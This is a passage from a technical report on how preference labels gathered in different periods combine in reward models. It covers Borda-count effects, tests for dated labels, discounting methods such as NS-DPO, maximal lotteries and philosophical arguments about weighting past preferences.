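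Proposition 5.1 of Shirali and colleagues extends the impossibility to any continuous relation between utility gaps and win rates. Without information about who gave which label, nobody can reliably learn the order of the mean utilities. This is consistent with Section 4, where the majorities follow mean utility if two periods have equal label shares and Bradley-Terry noise, because a developer can use that rule only if they already know that the data have this form. Even then, there is no limit to how many labels they might need. If A leads by 11 points of utility in one period and trails by 10 in the other, its mean lead is half a point, but its pooled win rate exceeds 50% by only about 0.0014 percentage points.

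Pairwise labels may also fail to reveal each period's preferences. Suppose early labelers rank A over B over C, late labelers rank them in reverse, and the two groups supply equal shares of the labels. Every pooled win rate is then 50%, as it would be if the early order were B over A over C and the late order its reverse. A developer could distinguish the two cases by asking labelers for their favorite of all three options, since nobody would pick B in the first case or A in the second.

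Chidambaram and colleagues studied this problem for annotators of unknown types. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they argue that pairwise labels alone can be insufficient, which favors comparisons of three responses or other richer feedback. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state the result more strongly, calling rankings of three or more responses necessary. That is fair if nothing else is known about the annotators, but knowing the number of types and the form of the noise might make up for the missing rankings. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that labelers who must pick a winner may consider the responses tied, so an even split need not mean disagreement.

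### Fitting a spread of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a method for detecting hidden context without recording it. Distributional preference learning gives each option a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. In the mean-and-variance version, a neural network returns a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation s(a) for each option, and the predicted win rate is

P(a beats b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

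where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. A large standard deviation pulls an option's predicted win rates toward 50%. In the categorical version, the network instead assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utility values.

The fitted spreads yield a summary figure called r²:

r² = (variance of the means across options) / (that variance + the average variance within options).

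An r² of 1 would mean that the options alone explain all the variation in utility. The lower the r², the more of the variation the method attributes to hidden context. An option's spread can also show where hidden context matters. In the artificial experiment from section 2, the method correctly gave wide spreads to the options above 0.8, whose utility depended on a coin flip.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then tried the method on the labels from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. Some labelers had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, and the combined data did not show which criterion each labeler had used. At first, however, the models could predict the criterion from the prompt, because the helpfulness data contained mostly ordinary requests and the harmlessness data contained mostly prompts written to provoke bad behavior.

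To properly hide which standard each label followed, Siththaranjan and colleagues picked half of the comparisons at random and had GPT-3.5 relabel them by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the human labeler, the two agreed 63% of the time, about as often as researchers and annotators agreed in the original project. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained versions of the language model Llama 2 on each kind of label and on both together.

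| Labels used for training | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave the lowest r² for the combined labels, as they should if the method detects the missing question. The size of the drop is less certain, because the models for the separate sets went through their labels twice and may have become more confident as a result. The models for the combined set went through theirs only once, which kept the amount of training equal.

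The prompt or the style of the responses may indicate the date, especially if each batch of labels used a newer chatbot. The date is then only partly hidden, and a neural reward model can learn different preferences for different periods without timestamps.

A low r² shows that something is missing, but it may not be time, because ordinary noise also lowers r². Suppose three options have utilities that stay at 2, 1 and 0 over time, and labelers judge each with normal noise of standard deviation 1. With unlimited labels, r² would be 0.40. If the noise were half as large, r² would be 0.73. So no threshold for r² can show that time matters. The r² of 0.53 is informative because the researchers could compare it with the figures for the separate sets, and a similar comparison for time would need dates.

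The method also assumes that the utilities of different options vary independently. A growing taste for short answers violates this, because it raises the utility of all short answers at once. More generally, Shirali and colleagues prove that when labels are anonymous, a large class of methods, including those that minimize an average loss over the labels, can't consistently estimate how much the utility gap between two responses varies from person to person. Distributional preference learning minimizes such a loss, so its estimates of spread depend on the assumed shape of the variation as well as on the labels.

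Suppose A beats B 90% of the time in one period and loses 90% of the time in another, and each period supplies half the labels. Two labels from the same period agree 82% of the time, while two labels drawn at random from the pool agree only 50% of the time. A developer who knew which labels came from the same batch could detect this difference without knowing when any batch was collected. Shirali and colleagues apply a similar idea to people and improve on DPO by using pairs of labels from the same user.

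### Response times as extra information

Response times can show how strongly people prefer one option to another, which their choices alone may not. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence and chooses one option if it reaches +b first, or the other if it reaches −b first. The evidence drifts at a speed v equal to the difference in utility between the options, so a strong preference usually leads to a quick decision. Without the response times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry, with a win rate of σ(2bv).

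In the example with the 4-point lead and the 0.4-point deficit, the pooled win rate is 50% whether A or B has the strong supporters, but response times distinguish the two cases. If b is 1/2, which gives the standard Bradley-Terry win rates, people with the 4-point preference take about half as long to decide, on average, as the others. Quick choices therefore mostly favor the option with the strong supporters, and slow ones lean toward the other.

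Echenique and colleagues turn this into an estimate of the mean utility difference. They score a choice of one option as +1 and of the other as −1, multiply each score by a weight that depends on the response time, and average the results. Fast choices get much larger weights than slow ones. If b is known, the average is correct in expectation for any mix of preferences, even if each person makes only one choice. If b is unknown, they estimate it from how common very fast responses are.

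In their tests on synthetic data and on real choices between smaller, earlier and larger, later rewards, the method performed as well as a version that was given b. A method that used only the choices had an error that didn't shrink with more data. These decisions were simpler than choosing between two chatbot answers, where people spend much of the response time reading. Echenique and colleagues discuss an adjustment for time not spent deciding, but standard preference datasets don't record response times.

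Their main assumption is that everyone has the same b. A larger b means that a person waits for more evidence and decides more consistently. If labelers hurry more as they gain practice, their b would fall during a project, and the method could overestimate the strength of their preferences because they answer faster. Echenique and colleagues propose adjustments for this as well. Even if the method works perfectly, it recovers only the mean utility and doesn't show whether preferences varied by date or between people on the same day.

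### A test for dated labels

With timestamps, a developer can ask whether separate scores for each period explain the labels better than one set of scores does.

1. Choose the periods before looking at the win rates, for example by starting a new one with each batch of labels. Trying many dates and keeping the most striking one would make chance differences look real.
2. Check that the comparisons within each period satisfy the condition from section 5, so that finite best-fitting scores exist.
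3. Fit one set of scores to all the labels and another set to each period. For every fit, add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the recorded labels. Call the total ℓ for the pooled fit and ℓ_t for period t.
4. Calculate the likelihood-ratio statistic G = 2 · (Σ_t ℓ_t − ℓ).

G is never negative, because separate scores can always match the labels at least as well. For n options and T periods, the separate fits have T(n − 1) free score differences and the pooled fit has n − 1. If preferences never changed and follow the Bradley-Terry model, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with

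(T − 1)(n − 1)

degrees of freedom. If options enter or leave, with n_t of them present in period t, the number is Σ_t (n_t − 1) − (n − 1).

In the example from section 1, A's win rate over B falls from 70% to 50%. With 100 labels in each half, G is 8.4. With one degree of freedom, G would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time if the win rate had not changed, so this is good evidence of a change.

Dates can greatly reduce the number of labels the developer needs. The cycle in section 4, with 60% early labels, would take about 5,300 labels per pair to become visible in the pooled majorities. With dates, 50 labels per pair would give a G of about 83 if the recorded win rates matched the true ones, far above the 5% threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom.

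The test also works when opposite preferences cancel out completely in the pooled data. Suppose three options have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 in the early period and 0, 1 and 2 in the late period, and each period supplies half the labels. The same 50 labels per pair would then give a G of about 55, even though every pooled win rate is 50%.

The test can also give a false positive when each period contains different comparisons. Suppose three groups of labelers, always equal in size, hold the three rotating orders from section 4. If the early labels omit C against A and the late labels omit A against B, the early fit ranks A first and the late fit ranks B first, as explained in section 4, so G would be large even though no win rate had changed.

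Shuffling the dates avoids this error. The developer randomly reassigns the dates among the labels of each pair, refits the scores and recalculates G, perhaps a thousand times. Each pair keeps the same number of labels in each period, so the shuffled results show how large G can get without any change in the win rates. The real G is convincing evidence of a change if it exceeds at least 95% of the shuffled values. This test still treats labels as independent, which they aren't if each labeler contributed many of them.

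A significant result doesn't necessarily mean that the order of preference changed. If labelers became more careless, all win rates would move toward 50%, which would also produce a large G. To check for this, the developer can fit a single set of scores with one multiplier per period that stretches or shrinks all the gaps between scores. If separate scores for each period still fit much better, in a test with (T − 1)(n − 2) degrees of freedom, a change in consistency isn't the whole explanation.

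With enough labels, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant, so the developer should also test predictions on held-out labels. They can set aside a fifth of the labels from each period, fit the pooled and separate scores to the rest, and compare the average loss on the held-out labels. In the example where A's win rate falls from 70% to 50%, using the correct rate for each half would lower the loss from 0.673 to 0.652 per label, about 3%. If the separate scores predict worse, the periods were too short or the change was too small to be worth modeling.

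This second check matters most for neural reward models, because they have no simple count of free scores for calculating degrees of freedom. A developer can train one model with the period as an extra input and another with the periods shuffled. If the real periods give better predictions, they carry information that the prompt and the responses don't already contain.

### A poor fit that time does not explain

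Without dates, a developer can't tell whether time matters just from signs that a single set of scores fits badly, as the study of Chatbot Arena votes by Bakshi and colleagues shows. From data covering April 2023 to August 2024, they used the 1.14 million decisive votes on pairs of models with at least 50 such votes. Section 3 gave the factors by which they had to stretch the score gaps between related models to match the votes, where unrelated models had a factor of 1.

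Adding the three factors gave a likelihood-ratio statistic of 177.6 with three degrees of freedom. The votes varied 1.71 times as much as independent votes would, so Bakshi and colleagues divided the statistic by 1.71. The result, 104, was still far too large to be due to chance.

Time could have produced this pattern. Just after a model launches, Arena shows it often, frequently against its predecessor. If most votes between two related models came from those weeks and most votes against their other opponents came from different weeks, the scores would combine results from different groups of voters. Bakshi and colleagues therefore gave every model a separate score for each week, so that it was compared only with opponents from the same week.

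| Analysis | Versions of one model | Sizes of one generation | Other models from one lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per model | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Separate scores for each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Without each model's first four weeks | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

Using weekly scores barely changed the factors, and leaving out the launch weeks increased the factor for versions. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a factor of 0.99, so launching at about the same time didn't make votes more lopsided. In a smaller set of votes from April to July 2025, the factors with weekly scores were 1.21, 1.35 and 1.24.

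A single score per model fitted the votes poorly, but shifts from week to week did not explain the poor fit. Voters' preferences may still have changed, because the weekly scores could have moved a great deal without affecting these factors, and the check did not test whether the scores had moved.

The study also shows that a statistically significant effect can have little practical use. Despite the large likelihood-ratio statistic, correcting for related models improved predictions of randomly held-out votes by only about 0.1%, mostly by predicting ties better.

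### Separating changed tastes from other changes

If the period test shows a real difference, the cause could still be new labelers, new instructions or a different mix of prompts. Collecting more labels in the same way wouldn't separate these causes, because the causes would keep changing together. The developer has to hold some of them fixed by keeping a random sample of early pairs and having them labeled again later.

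| Late labels to collect | Labels to compare them with | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Early pairs, original labelers, original instructions | The same people's early labels | The labelers' own judgments changed |
| Early pairs, new labelers, original instructions | The original labelers' late labels | The new labelers have different preferences |
| Early pairs, original labelers, new instructions | Their late labels under the original instructions | The instructions changed the answers |

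If none of these comparisons shows a difference but the ordinary labels still do, the likely cause is a change in the prompts or responses. New responses can change which qualities matter in a comparison even when every labeler's taste stays the same.

People also contradict themselves when nothing has changed. A labeler who chooses A over B with 73% probability will give different answers on two occasions 39% of the time. The developer therefore needs a baseline from people who relabel some pairs after only a few days. If labelers disagree with their earlier answers more often after six months than after a few days, something has probably changed.

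The direction of the changes is a second clue. With constant preferences, a switch from A to B is as likely as a switch from B to A. Suppose labelers change their labels on 60 pairs, and 42 of the changes favor the shorter response while 18 favor the longer one. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so the labelers have probably come to like shorter responses more. This test works only if the developer doesn't select the pairs by their first label. If the first label had favored the longer response in every pair, every change would favor the shorter one, even if preferences were constant.

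Even having the same people relabel the data doesn't completely isolate changes in taste. Labelers may remember their first answers and repeat them, which would hide a change. They may also have become better at spotting errors, which would change their answers even if their values stayed the same. And a change among paid labelers doesn't show that the chatbot's users changed in the same way.

Arena votes can't provide this kind of evidence because each prompt is judged only once, as Bakshi and colleagues point out. Chen and colleagues found no trend in people's choices between unchanged models (section 1), but the voters and their prompts could still have changed, and opposite changes could have canceled out. Raheja and Pochhi assert that preferences shift over time but cite no measurement. A developer who kept a few hundred early pairs and could still reach the original labelers could measure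 any shift directly.

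## Other rules for combining periods and what they return

A developer with dated labels doesn't have to accept the pooled Borda ranking. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues point out in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that once a preference model takes the context as an input, the developer can choose how to combine contexts, such as by Borda count, expected utility, or juries whose members the developer picks. The developer has the same choice when the context is the period, and some of the alternatives work even without dates.

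The table applies six rules to the running example with a 60% early share. Early labelers rank C first, then B, then A, while late labelers have the reverse ranking and stronger preferences. All results were calculated for this report.

| Rule | Data it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Borda count | Pooled win rates | C, B, A (51.1%, 50.0%, 48.9%) |
| Borda count, equal weight per period | Win rates of each period | A, B, C (56.3%, 50.0%, 43.7%) |
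| Borda count of the latest period alone | Win rates of the late period | A, B, C (93.1%, 50.0%, 6.9%) |
| Mean utility | Utilities of each period in the same units | A, B, C (1.6, 1.4, 1.2) |
| Copeland's rule | Pooled majorities | Three-way tie |
| Maximal lottery | Pooled win rates | A random choice: about 22% A, 57% B, 22% C |

### Rules that need only pooled win rates

Copeland's rule ranks each option by the number of rivals it beats by a majority. In any cycle of three options, each option beats one rival and loses to the other, so the rule returns a tie whatever the size of the majorities. With few labels, chance errors in the recorded majorities would usually break the tie. At 101 labels per pair, the recorded majorities form the true cycle only about 28% of the time (section 4), and most other outcomes give a single Copeland winner.

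The maximin rule ranks each option by its worst result. In the pooled win rates, A's worst result is 46.4% (against C), while B and C each have a worst result of 48.6%, so B and C tie for first.

In an appendix to their paper on hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues ask which voting rules a developer can compute from pooled win rates alone. Copeland's rule and maximin can both be computed this way, though the paper's version of maximin uses only majorities, so it would return a three-way tie here. Scoring rules give each option points for its place in every ranking, and the only ones that can be computed from pooled win rates are the Borda count and its rescaled versions.

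Their proof compares two cases from section 6. In both, voters split evenly on every pair. In the first case, half the voters rank A over B over C and half rank the reverse, so B gets only middle scores, while in the second, A gets only middle scores. If two middle scores were worth more or less than a top score plus a bottom score, A and B would swap places between the cases, even though the win rates are the same. The points must therefore be evenly spaced, as in the Borda count.

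Plurality voting, which counts only first places, fails this test. In the running example, with the Gumbel noise from section 1, labelers asked to name their favorite would choose C 40.5% of the time, A 40.1% and B 19.4%. B would come last, although the maximal lottery selects it most often.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery assigns each option a probability so that no other option or lottery wins, on average, more than half of the pooled comparisons against it. If one option beats every other by a majority, it gets all the probability. If instead every option loses to some other, as in rock-paper-scissors, the lottery splits the probability among several options, because a rival could beat any single one.

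For three options in a cycle, the probabilities have a simple form. Let x, y and z be the margins above 50% for A over B, B over C and C over A. For B to gain nothing against the lottery, A's advantage over B must cancel B's advantage over C, so A's probability times x must equal C's probability times y. The corresponding conditions for A and C then give

A : B : C = y : z : x.

Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C's majority over A is 3.6 points and the other two margins are 1.4 points each, so B gets more than half the probability. With more than three options, a linear program finds the lottery.

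*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) traces the rule to work by Fishburn in 1984. It returned as a training method in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). This method uses a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one people would choose, instead of scoring each response. Two chatbots then compete to give the response that the model predicts people would choose. At the equilibrium, neither can improve its chances by changing how often it gives each response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* states that this equilibrium is the maximal lottery for a single prompt when there is no penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. In an experiment in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a language model trained with a related method on cyclic preferences among three colors gave each color about a third of the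 time.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* argues that such a mixture represents diverse preferences better than a single winner, and that it changes less when the population shifts slightly. In its example, which has three types of people in nearly equal numbers, a slight shift in their shares changes the lottery's probabilities only slightly, but abruptly changes which response has the highest reward.

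In the running example, the lottery's probabilities change smoothly only inside the cycle. A has a probability of 100% until the early share reaches 55.9%, where the lottery jumps to an even split between A and C. B's probability then rises from 26% at an early share of 58% to 75% at 61%. At 62.2%, B's probability reaches 100%, and the lottery then jumps to C. The lottery moves from A to C in several steps, all within about six points of label share.

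Nash learning also has a stronger guarantee on mean utility. Gölz and colleagues proved that it attains the best possible worst-case distortion, the limit K from section 3, as the number of labels grows. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) reports that this guarantee holds even if training must keep the chatbot close to its earlier behavior, a constraint that makes the standard fit's guarantee much weaker. In the running example, the lottery's mean utility is 1.4, compared with 1.2 for C, the pooled fit's winner.

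The guarantee applies to the whole population and not to groups within it, as *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees* also notes, so it doesn't protect the labelers from any single period. Late labelers would choose A over a draw from the lottery 82% of the time, and early labelers would choose C over a draw 71% of the time. If today's users resemble the late labelers, more than a fifth of the chatbot's answers would be their least favorite response.

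Exact copies affect the lottery less than they affect the Borda count. Two extra copies of B, which reversed the whole Borda ranking in section 3, would only split B's 57% among three identical options. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that near-copies can change the lottery however close they are to the original. For example, if A wins every majority vote and a slightly better version of A is added, the new version takes all of A's probability.

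### Recency weighting changes the voting weights

Suppose a developer multiplies the loss on each early label by some number v and leaves the late labels alone. The proof in section 2 also works for weighted labels, so the fit still ranks options by Borda count, but the early period's voting weight is now

0.6v / (0.6v + 0.4).

In the table's three Borda rows, v is 1 for pooling, 2/3 for equal weight per period, and 0 for the latest period alone. The ranking changes from C, B, A to A, B, C once v falls below about 0.94, so reducing the weight of early labels by 7% is enough to change the winner. If 80% of the labels were early, v would have to fall below 0.35.

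Son and colleagues applied this idea to language models. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), uses the dated rewards from section 1. To estimate the rewards at the current step T, it multiplies the usual DPO loss on a label from step t by

γ^(T − t − 1),

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The newest labels have weight 1, and with γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight every 13.5 steps. If the running example covered 100 steps with equally many labels, this discount would cut the early period's voting weight from 60% to 12%. Any γ below about 0.9988 would already put A first.

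Son and colleagues prove a bound on the reward that their method loses, relative to the best possible chatbot for the current preferences. Apart from logarithmic factors, the loss is at most proportional to

d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4),

where n is the number of labels, d the number of features that describe a response, and B an upper limit on the total change in preferences. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences are constant. The proof covers chatbots whose preferences depend linearly on the features. It also sets γ according to B, which a developer rarely knows.

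Son and colleagues created the preference changes in their experiments, so they knew the correct answers. In a small artificial problem with 16 responses, preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually for 33, and then stayed fixed again. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of the final preferences correctly for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97. A sliding window, which drops all labels older than a cutoff, ended up about as accurate if it covered only the final stable stretch. Longer windows included conflicting labels, and a ten-step window slowed training.

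They then trained a version of Llama 2 on three kinds of data.

| Simulated change | Result for current preferences |
|---|---|
| Survey answers move gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | NS-DPO above 60% accuracy, standard methods around 55% |
| One reward model supplies the labels up to a certain step, and another supplies them afterwards | NS-DPO ahead by up to 20 points when most labels change and the switch comes late |
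| Labels move gradually from favoring helpfulness to favoring safety | NS-DPO ahead of standard DPO by more than 10 points |

A late switch matters so much because of the voting weights. When the second reward model took over at step 81, the old labels made up 80% of the data. With γ = 0.95, they carried only about 35% of the total weight, so the new labels had the majority.

These tests favor discounting because they score the chatbot only on the newest preferences. In one set of experiments on helpfulness and safety, Son and colleagues also calculated γ from the known date of the switch. With natural logarithms, their formula gives every label from before the switch less than 1% of the weight of the newest labels. In practice, a developer would have to estimate that date or choose γ by testing on recent held-out labels.

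Son and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when preferences were constant, and concluded that the method does no harm if there is little drift. This result probably depends on having plenty of labels. Over 100 equal steps, a weighted average with γ = 0.95 is only as precise as a plain average of about 39 steps, so its random error is 1.6 times that of a plain average of all 100.

They also added the time step to the prompt, but this hardly improved on standard DPO. One possible reason is that the test used step 101, which never appeared in training. More generally, Pitis and colleagues found that preference models often don't take full account of added context. Training on more than 20,000 paired examples, in which a change of context reverses the preferred response, greatly improved the models' use of context. A developer who wants one model to learn each period's preferences may need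 similar pairs, with the same responses labeled in different periods.

### Partial forgetting since NS-DPO

A single discount treats every old label as equally outdated, so if only some users have changed their minds, it also discards useful information about the rest. *PEARL* (2026) proposes selective forgetting for this case. In one simulation, three quarters of the users changed quickly and then settled. All methods lost reward during the change, but PEARL recovered afterwards and finished 3.6 points ahead of a greedy method.

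*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) provides evidence from real people, who answered questions in several sessions. The researchers trained separate models on each participant's answers. For some participants, the models' errors on later answers grew over time in three of the four settings tested, as one would expect if those participants' preferences had changed from those in the training data.

Training in stages also favors recent labels, but without an explicit voting weight. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained a chatbot with DPO first on harmlessness labels and then on helpfulness labels, both from Bai and colleagues' data. During the second stage, the more harmless response's average score lead fell by about 24%, from 0.925 to 0.707. The pattern was different on another dataset with labels for verbosity and coherence, so training order alone doesn't determine how much influence the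 old labels keep.

Some methods add a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes this as fitting current preferences while retaining earlier behavior. If the penalty grows with the squared distance between new and old scores, section 2's equation for the best fit becomes

λ · s(a) + (predicted win total of a) = (late win total of a) + λ · s_old(a).

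By the same argument as in section 2, the fit ranks options by the right side. The late period contributes a Borda count but the early period its fitted scores, in which strong preferences keep their full size. In the running example, A ranks first if λ is below 0.86 and C if it is above. Methods that penalize changes in a chatbot's response probabilities use different equations, but they can also give early preferences a weight that nobody chose directly.

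### Why utilities from different periods may not be comparable

Instead of using the Borda count for dated labels, a developer could fit each period separately and average the scores to get a mean utility. However, a Bradley-Terry fit determines only the differences between options within a period, in units set by the noise, so scores from different periods may not be on the same scale. A lead of 1 point could reflect a small preference among careful labelers or a larger one among careless labelers.

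The mean utilities in the table assume that the noise was the same in both periods. Suppose the early labelers were noisier, so that each point of their fitted scores stands for m points on the late scale. The mean utilities are then 1.6 for A, 0.8 + 0.6m for B and 1.2m for C. The ranking reverses if m exceeds 4/3, meaning the early labelers' noise was more than a third larger. This difference in noise could not be detected from the labels, because the fitted scores would be the same.

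Averaging doesn't require the developer to know the overall level of utility in each period. Adding 10 points to every early utility would raise all three means by 6 points and leave their order unchanged. But a developer might instead want to protect the worst period by choosing the option whose lowest utility in any period is highest, and then the winner depends on those levels.

| Constant added to the fitted utilities | Lowest utility of A | Lowest utility of B | Lowest utility of C | Winner |
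|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |
| 10 in the early period | 4 | 2 | 0 | A |
| 10 in the late period | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |

All three rows fit the same labels equally well, so the developer needs outside information to choose between them. To set the units, labelers in each period could compare the same pair of responses, chosen so that their true difference is unlikely to change, such as a correct and an incorrect calculation. If the correct one won 88% of the time early and 73% late, its fitted lead would have fallen from 2 points to 1, and the developer could double the late scores to match. This works only if the labelers' noise on this pair is typical of their noise on other pairs.

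Levels require a judgment that isn't relative to another option, such as whether a response is acceptable at all. The "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena are judgments of this kind, but their meaning changed over time. The share of these votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pairs of models (section 1). Chen and colleagues' explanation is that people reject both responses when neither meets a threshold. The threshold may have risen, or people may have become better at noticing flaws.

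The change was similar across models, so Chen and colleagues could estimate it from some models and remove it from others. This correction reduced the average trend for frequently judged models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer can use fixed references in the same way to put absolute judgments from different months on a common scale. But the correction assumes that the references are worth the same every month. If people got less value from the same answers because their needs had changed, the correction would remove that real decline too.

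### Cautious choices and sets of reward models

Distributional preference learning, described in section 6, estimates a range of utilities for each option. A developer who wants to choose cautiously can rank options by a low quantile of this range instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 0.01 quantile, the value that the model estimates an option's utility will exceed 99% of the time.

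They tested this on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, each paired with one safe and one harmful response. A standard reward model trained on mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher about a quarter of the time. Using the low quantile of the categorical model's scores cut that rate by about half, with only a small loss in accuracy on ordinary requests. The improvement came from using the low quantile, since the same model's mean scores favored harmful responses more often than the standard model's scores did.

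When labels come from different periods, using a low quantile would protect any period with a substantial share of the labels if the estimated ranges were correct. But pooled labels give little basis for estimating those ranges, as section 6 showed. The mean-and-variance version can't represent the cycle in the running example, because it always predicts that the option with the higher mean will win a majority.

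Separate ranges also don't show which high and low utilities occur in the same period. They could show that A and C each have good and bad periods, but not that A's good period is C's bad one. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) therefore learn a set of complete reward models or chatbots, without needing to know which group each label came from. They call a candidate Pareto-optimal if no other does at least as well on every label and better on at least one. They prove that, when labels have no noise, the best chatbot for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal.

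Their search starts with random candidates and puts the labels in random order. It keeps the candidates that agree with the first label, then those that also agree with the next, and so on until one remains. If no remaining candidate agrees with a label, the search skips that label. It repeats this with new label orders, adds small random changes to the selected candidates, and starts again. In grid worlds, simulated robotics and the detection of harmful chatbot responses, the resulting sets served different groups better than the comparison methods did.

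Pareto-optimality rules out very little when two periods have opposite tastes. In the running example, every pair has labels in both directions. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with one direction for each pair, so switching rankings gains agreement with some labels but loses it with others. All six rankings are therefore Pareto-optimal, including four that match neither period.

A developer would therefore need another way to choose from the set. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues suggest selecting a model for each user from a few examples of that user's preferences. A developer could also use such examples to identify the period whose tastes the user shares. In the running example, a single choice of A over C is about eight times as likely under the late utilities as under the early ones.

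## Whether past periods should count as voters

The methods in the previous section let a developer give each period almost any weight, so the developer needs a reason to prefer one set of weights to another. Pooling weights each period in proportion to its number of labels. This sounds fair if we think of each period as a group of voters, since a larger group gets more votes in an election. The comparison holds only if each period has preferences of its own, those preferences have a claim to count, and we can weigh the claims against one another.

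### How far periods resemble voters

The premise that each period has its own preferences is true only loosely. A period's win rates can combine the choices of many labelers without matching any one labeler's preferences, and someone who labels in two periods counts in both. The developer also decides where one period ends and the next begins. Suppose an early and a late period each have half the weight. If the developer splits the late period in two and again weights all periods equally, the early period's weight falls to a third, although the labels are the same. Weighting periods by their share of the labels, as pooling does, avoids this problem because splitting a period also splits its weight. This is an advantage of pooling, but it doesn't show that those shares are the right weights.

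Counting a past period as a voter is harder to justify. People get a vote in an election largely because they will have to live with the result. Early labelers may still use the chatbot, but if their tastes have changed, they will use it with their new tastes. Next year's users will also live with the result, but their future tastes don't appear in the labels.

To weigh the claims against one another, we need a common scale for preferences from different periods, which the labels alone don't provide (section 7). A person may be able to compare her own past and present preferences from memory, but that doesn't help if the early and late labelers were different people.

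### One person as a collection of selves

Philosophers and economists have asked the same questions about individuals. In 1986, Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, to a single person who judges options from several points of view. Gregory Kavka argued in 1991 that conflicts within a person can have the same structure as conflicts between people. The students in section 4 whose preferences among marriage partners formed a cycle are an example, with traits in the place of voters.

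Arrow's theorem concerns methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. It proves that no such method can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers a to b, the overall ranking puts a above b (weak Pareto).
- No single voter always determines the overall ranking (no dictator).
- The overall order of a and b depends only on how the voters order a and b (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

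A developer who counts only the latest period makes that period a dictator. The Borda count violates independence, which is why near-copies could change the winner in section 3. When comparisons are uneven, the Bradley-Terry fit can even violate weak Pareto. In section 5, it ranked C above A although labelers in both periods preferred A to C.

Pettigrew (2018), in a draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, examines these conditions for a person whose values change. One of his characters, Aneri, must choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and police work would make her value conformity even more. Pettigrew argues that neither her present nor her future self should be a dictator, because choosing sensibly means weighing how well each job would suit the self who does it.

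He is willing to give up independence. If someone ranks three other options between a and b, she probably prefers a to b more strongly than if the two were neighbors, and the Borda count makes use of this clue. But the clue is unreliable, because a person may care a great deal about the difference between neighbors and hardly at all about the rest. Pettigrew therefore prefers to average utilities where they are available:

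U(a) = Σ_i α_i · u_i(a),

where u_i(a) is the utility of option a to self i, and the weights α_i add up to 1. If we replace selves with periods, this is the mean utility from section 3, except that someone has to choose the weights. Pettigrew's theory therefore supports treating a changing person as a group, but it doesn't support using the Borda count when utilities are known, or setting the weights by counting labels.

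He considers few weightings of the selves irrational. He suggests giving more weight to selves closely connected to the present self through shared memories and beliefs, shared values, or sacrifices that one self made for another. He rejects a duty to weight all selves equally, because equal weights could alienate people from their own present decisions.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call this theory a significant step forward but raise two problems. First, if a person resets the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans. A developer who chose new weights at every retraining could likewise steer a chatbot toward one style in spring and back in autumn. Second, people's present utilities may already take their future selves into account. An early labeler might choose a plain answer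 because she expects everyone to tire of the fashionable one. If the developer then adds weight for later tastes, those tastes count twice.

Carroll and colleagues also report that the philosopher L. A. Paul was not convinced by Pettigrew's theory. She had argued that people have no rational basis for decisions that will change who they are.

### A corrected fact and a change of fashion

The reason preferences changed affects how much weight early labels deserve, as two hypothetical projects illustrate. In the first, labelers compare two answers about a medicine, and 80% of early labelers prefer answer A. Then a study shows that the dose in A is dangerous, and only 10% of late labelers choose it. In the second, A is a formal answer and B a chatty one, and the share preferring A falls from 80% to 10% because fashions change.

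If 60% of the labels are early, A's pooled win rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52% in both projects. The fit ranks A first whenever more than 57% of the labels are early, whether A is dangerous or merely old-fashioned.

The simplest argument for counting only current preferences is that the chatbot will serve people as they are now. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to make a decision partly because of what one wanted ten years ago. On this view, B should rank first in both projects. That is clearly right for the medicine, and it is reasonable for the style of the answers if the new fashion lasts at least until the next retraining.

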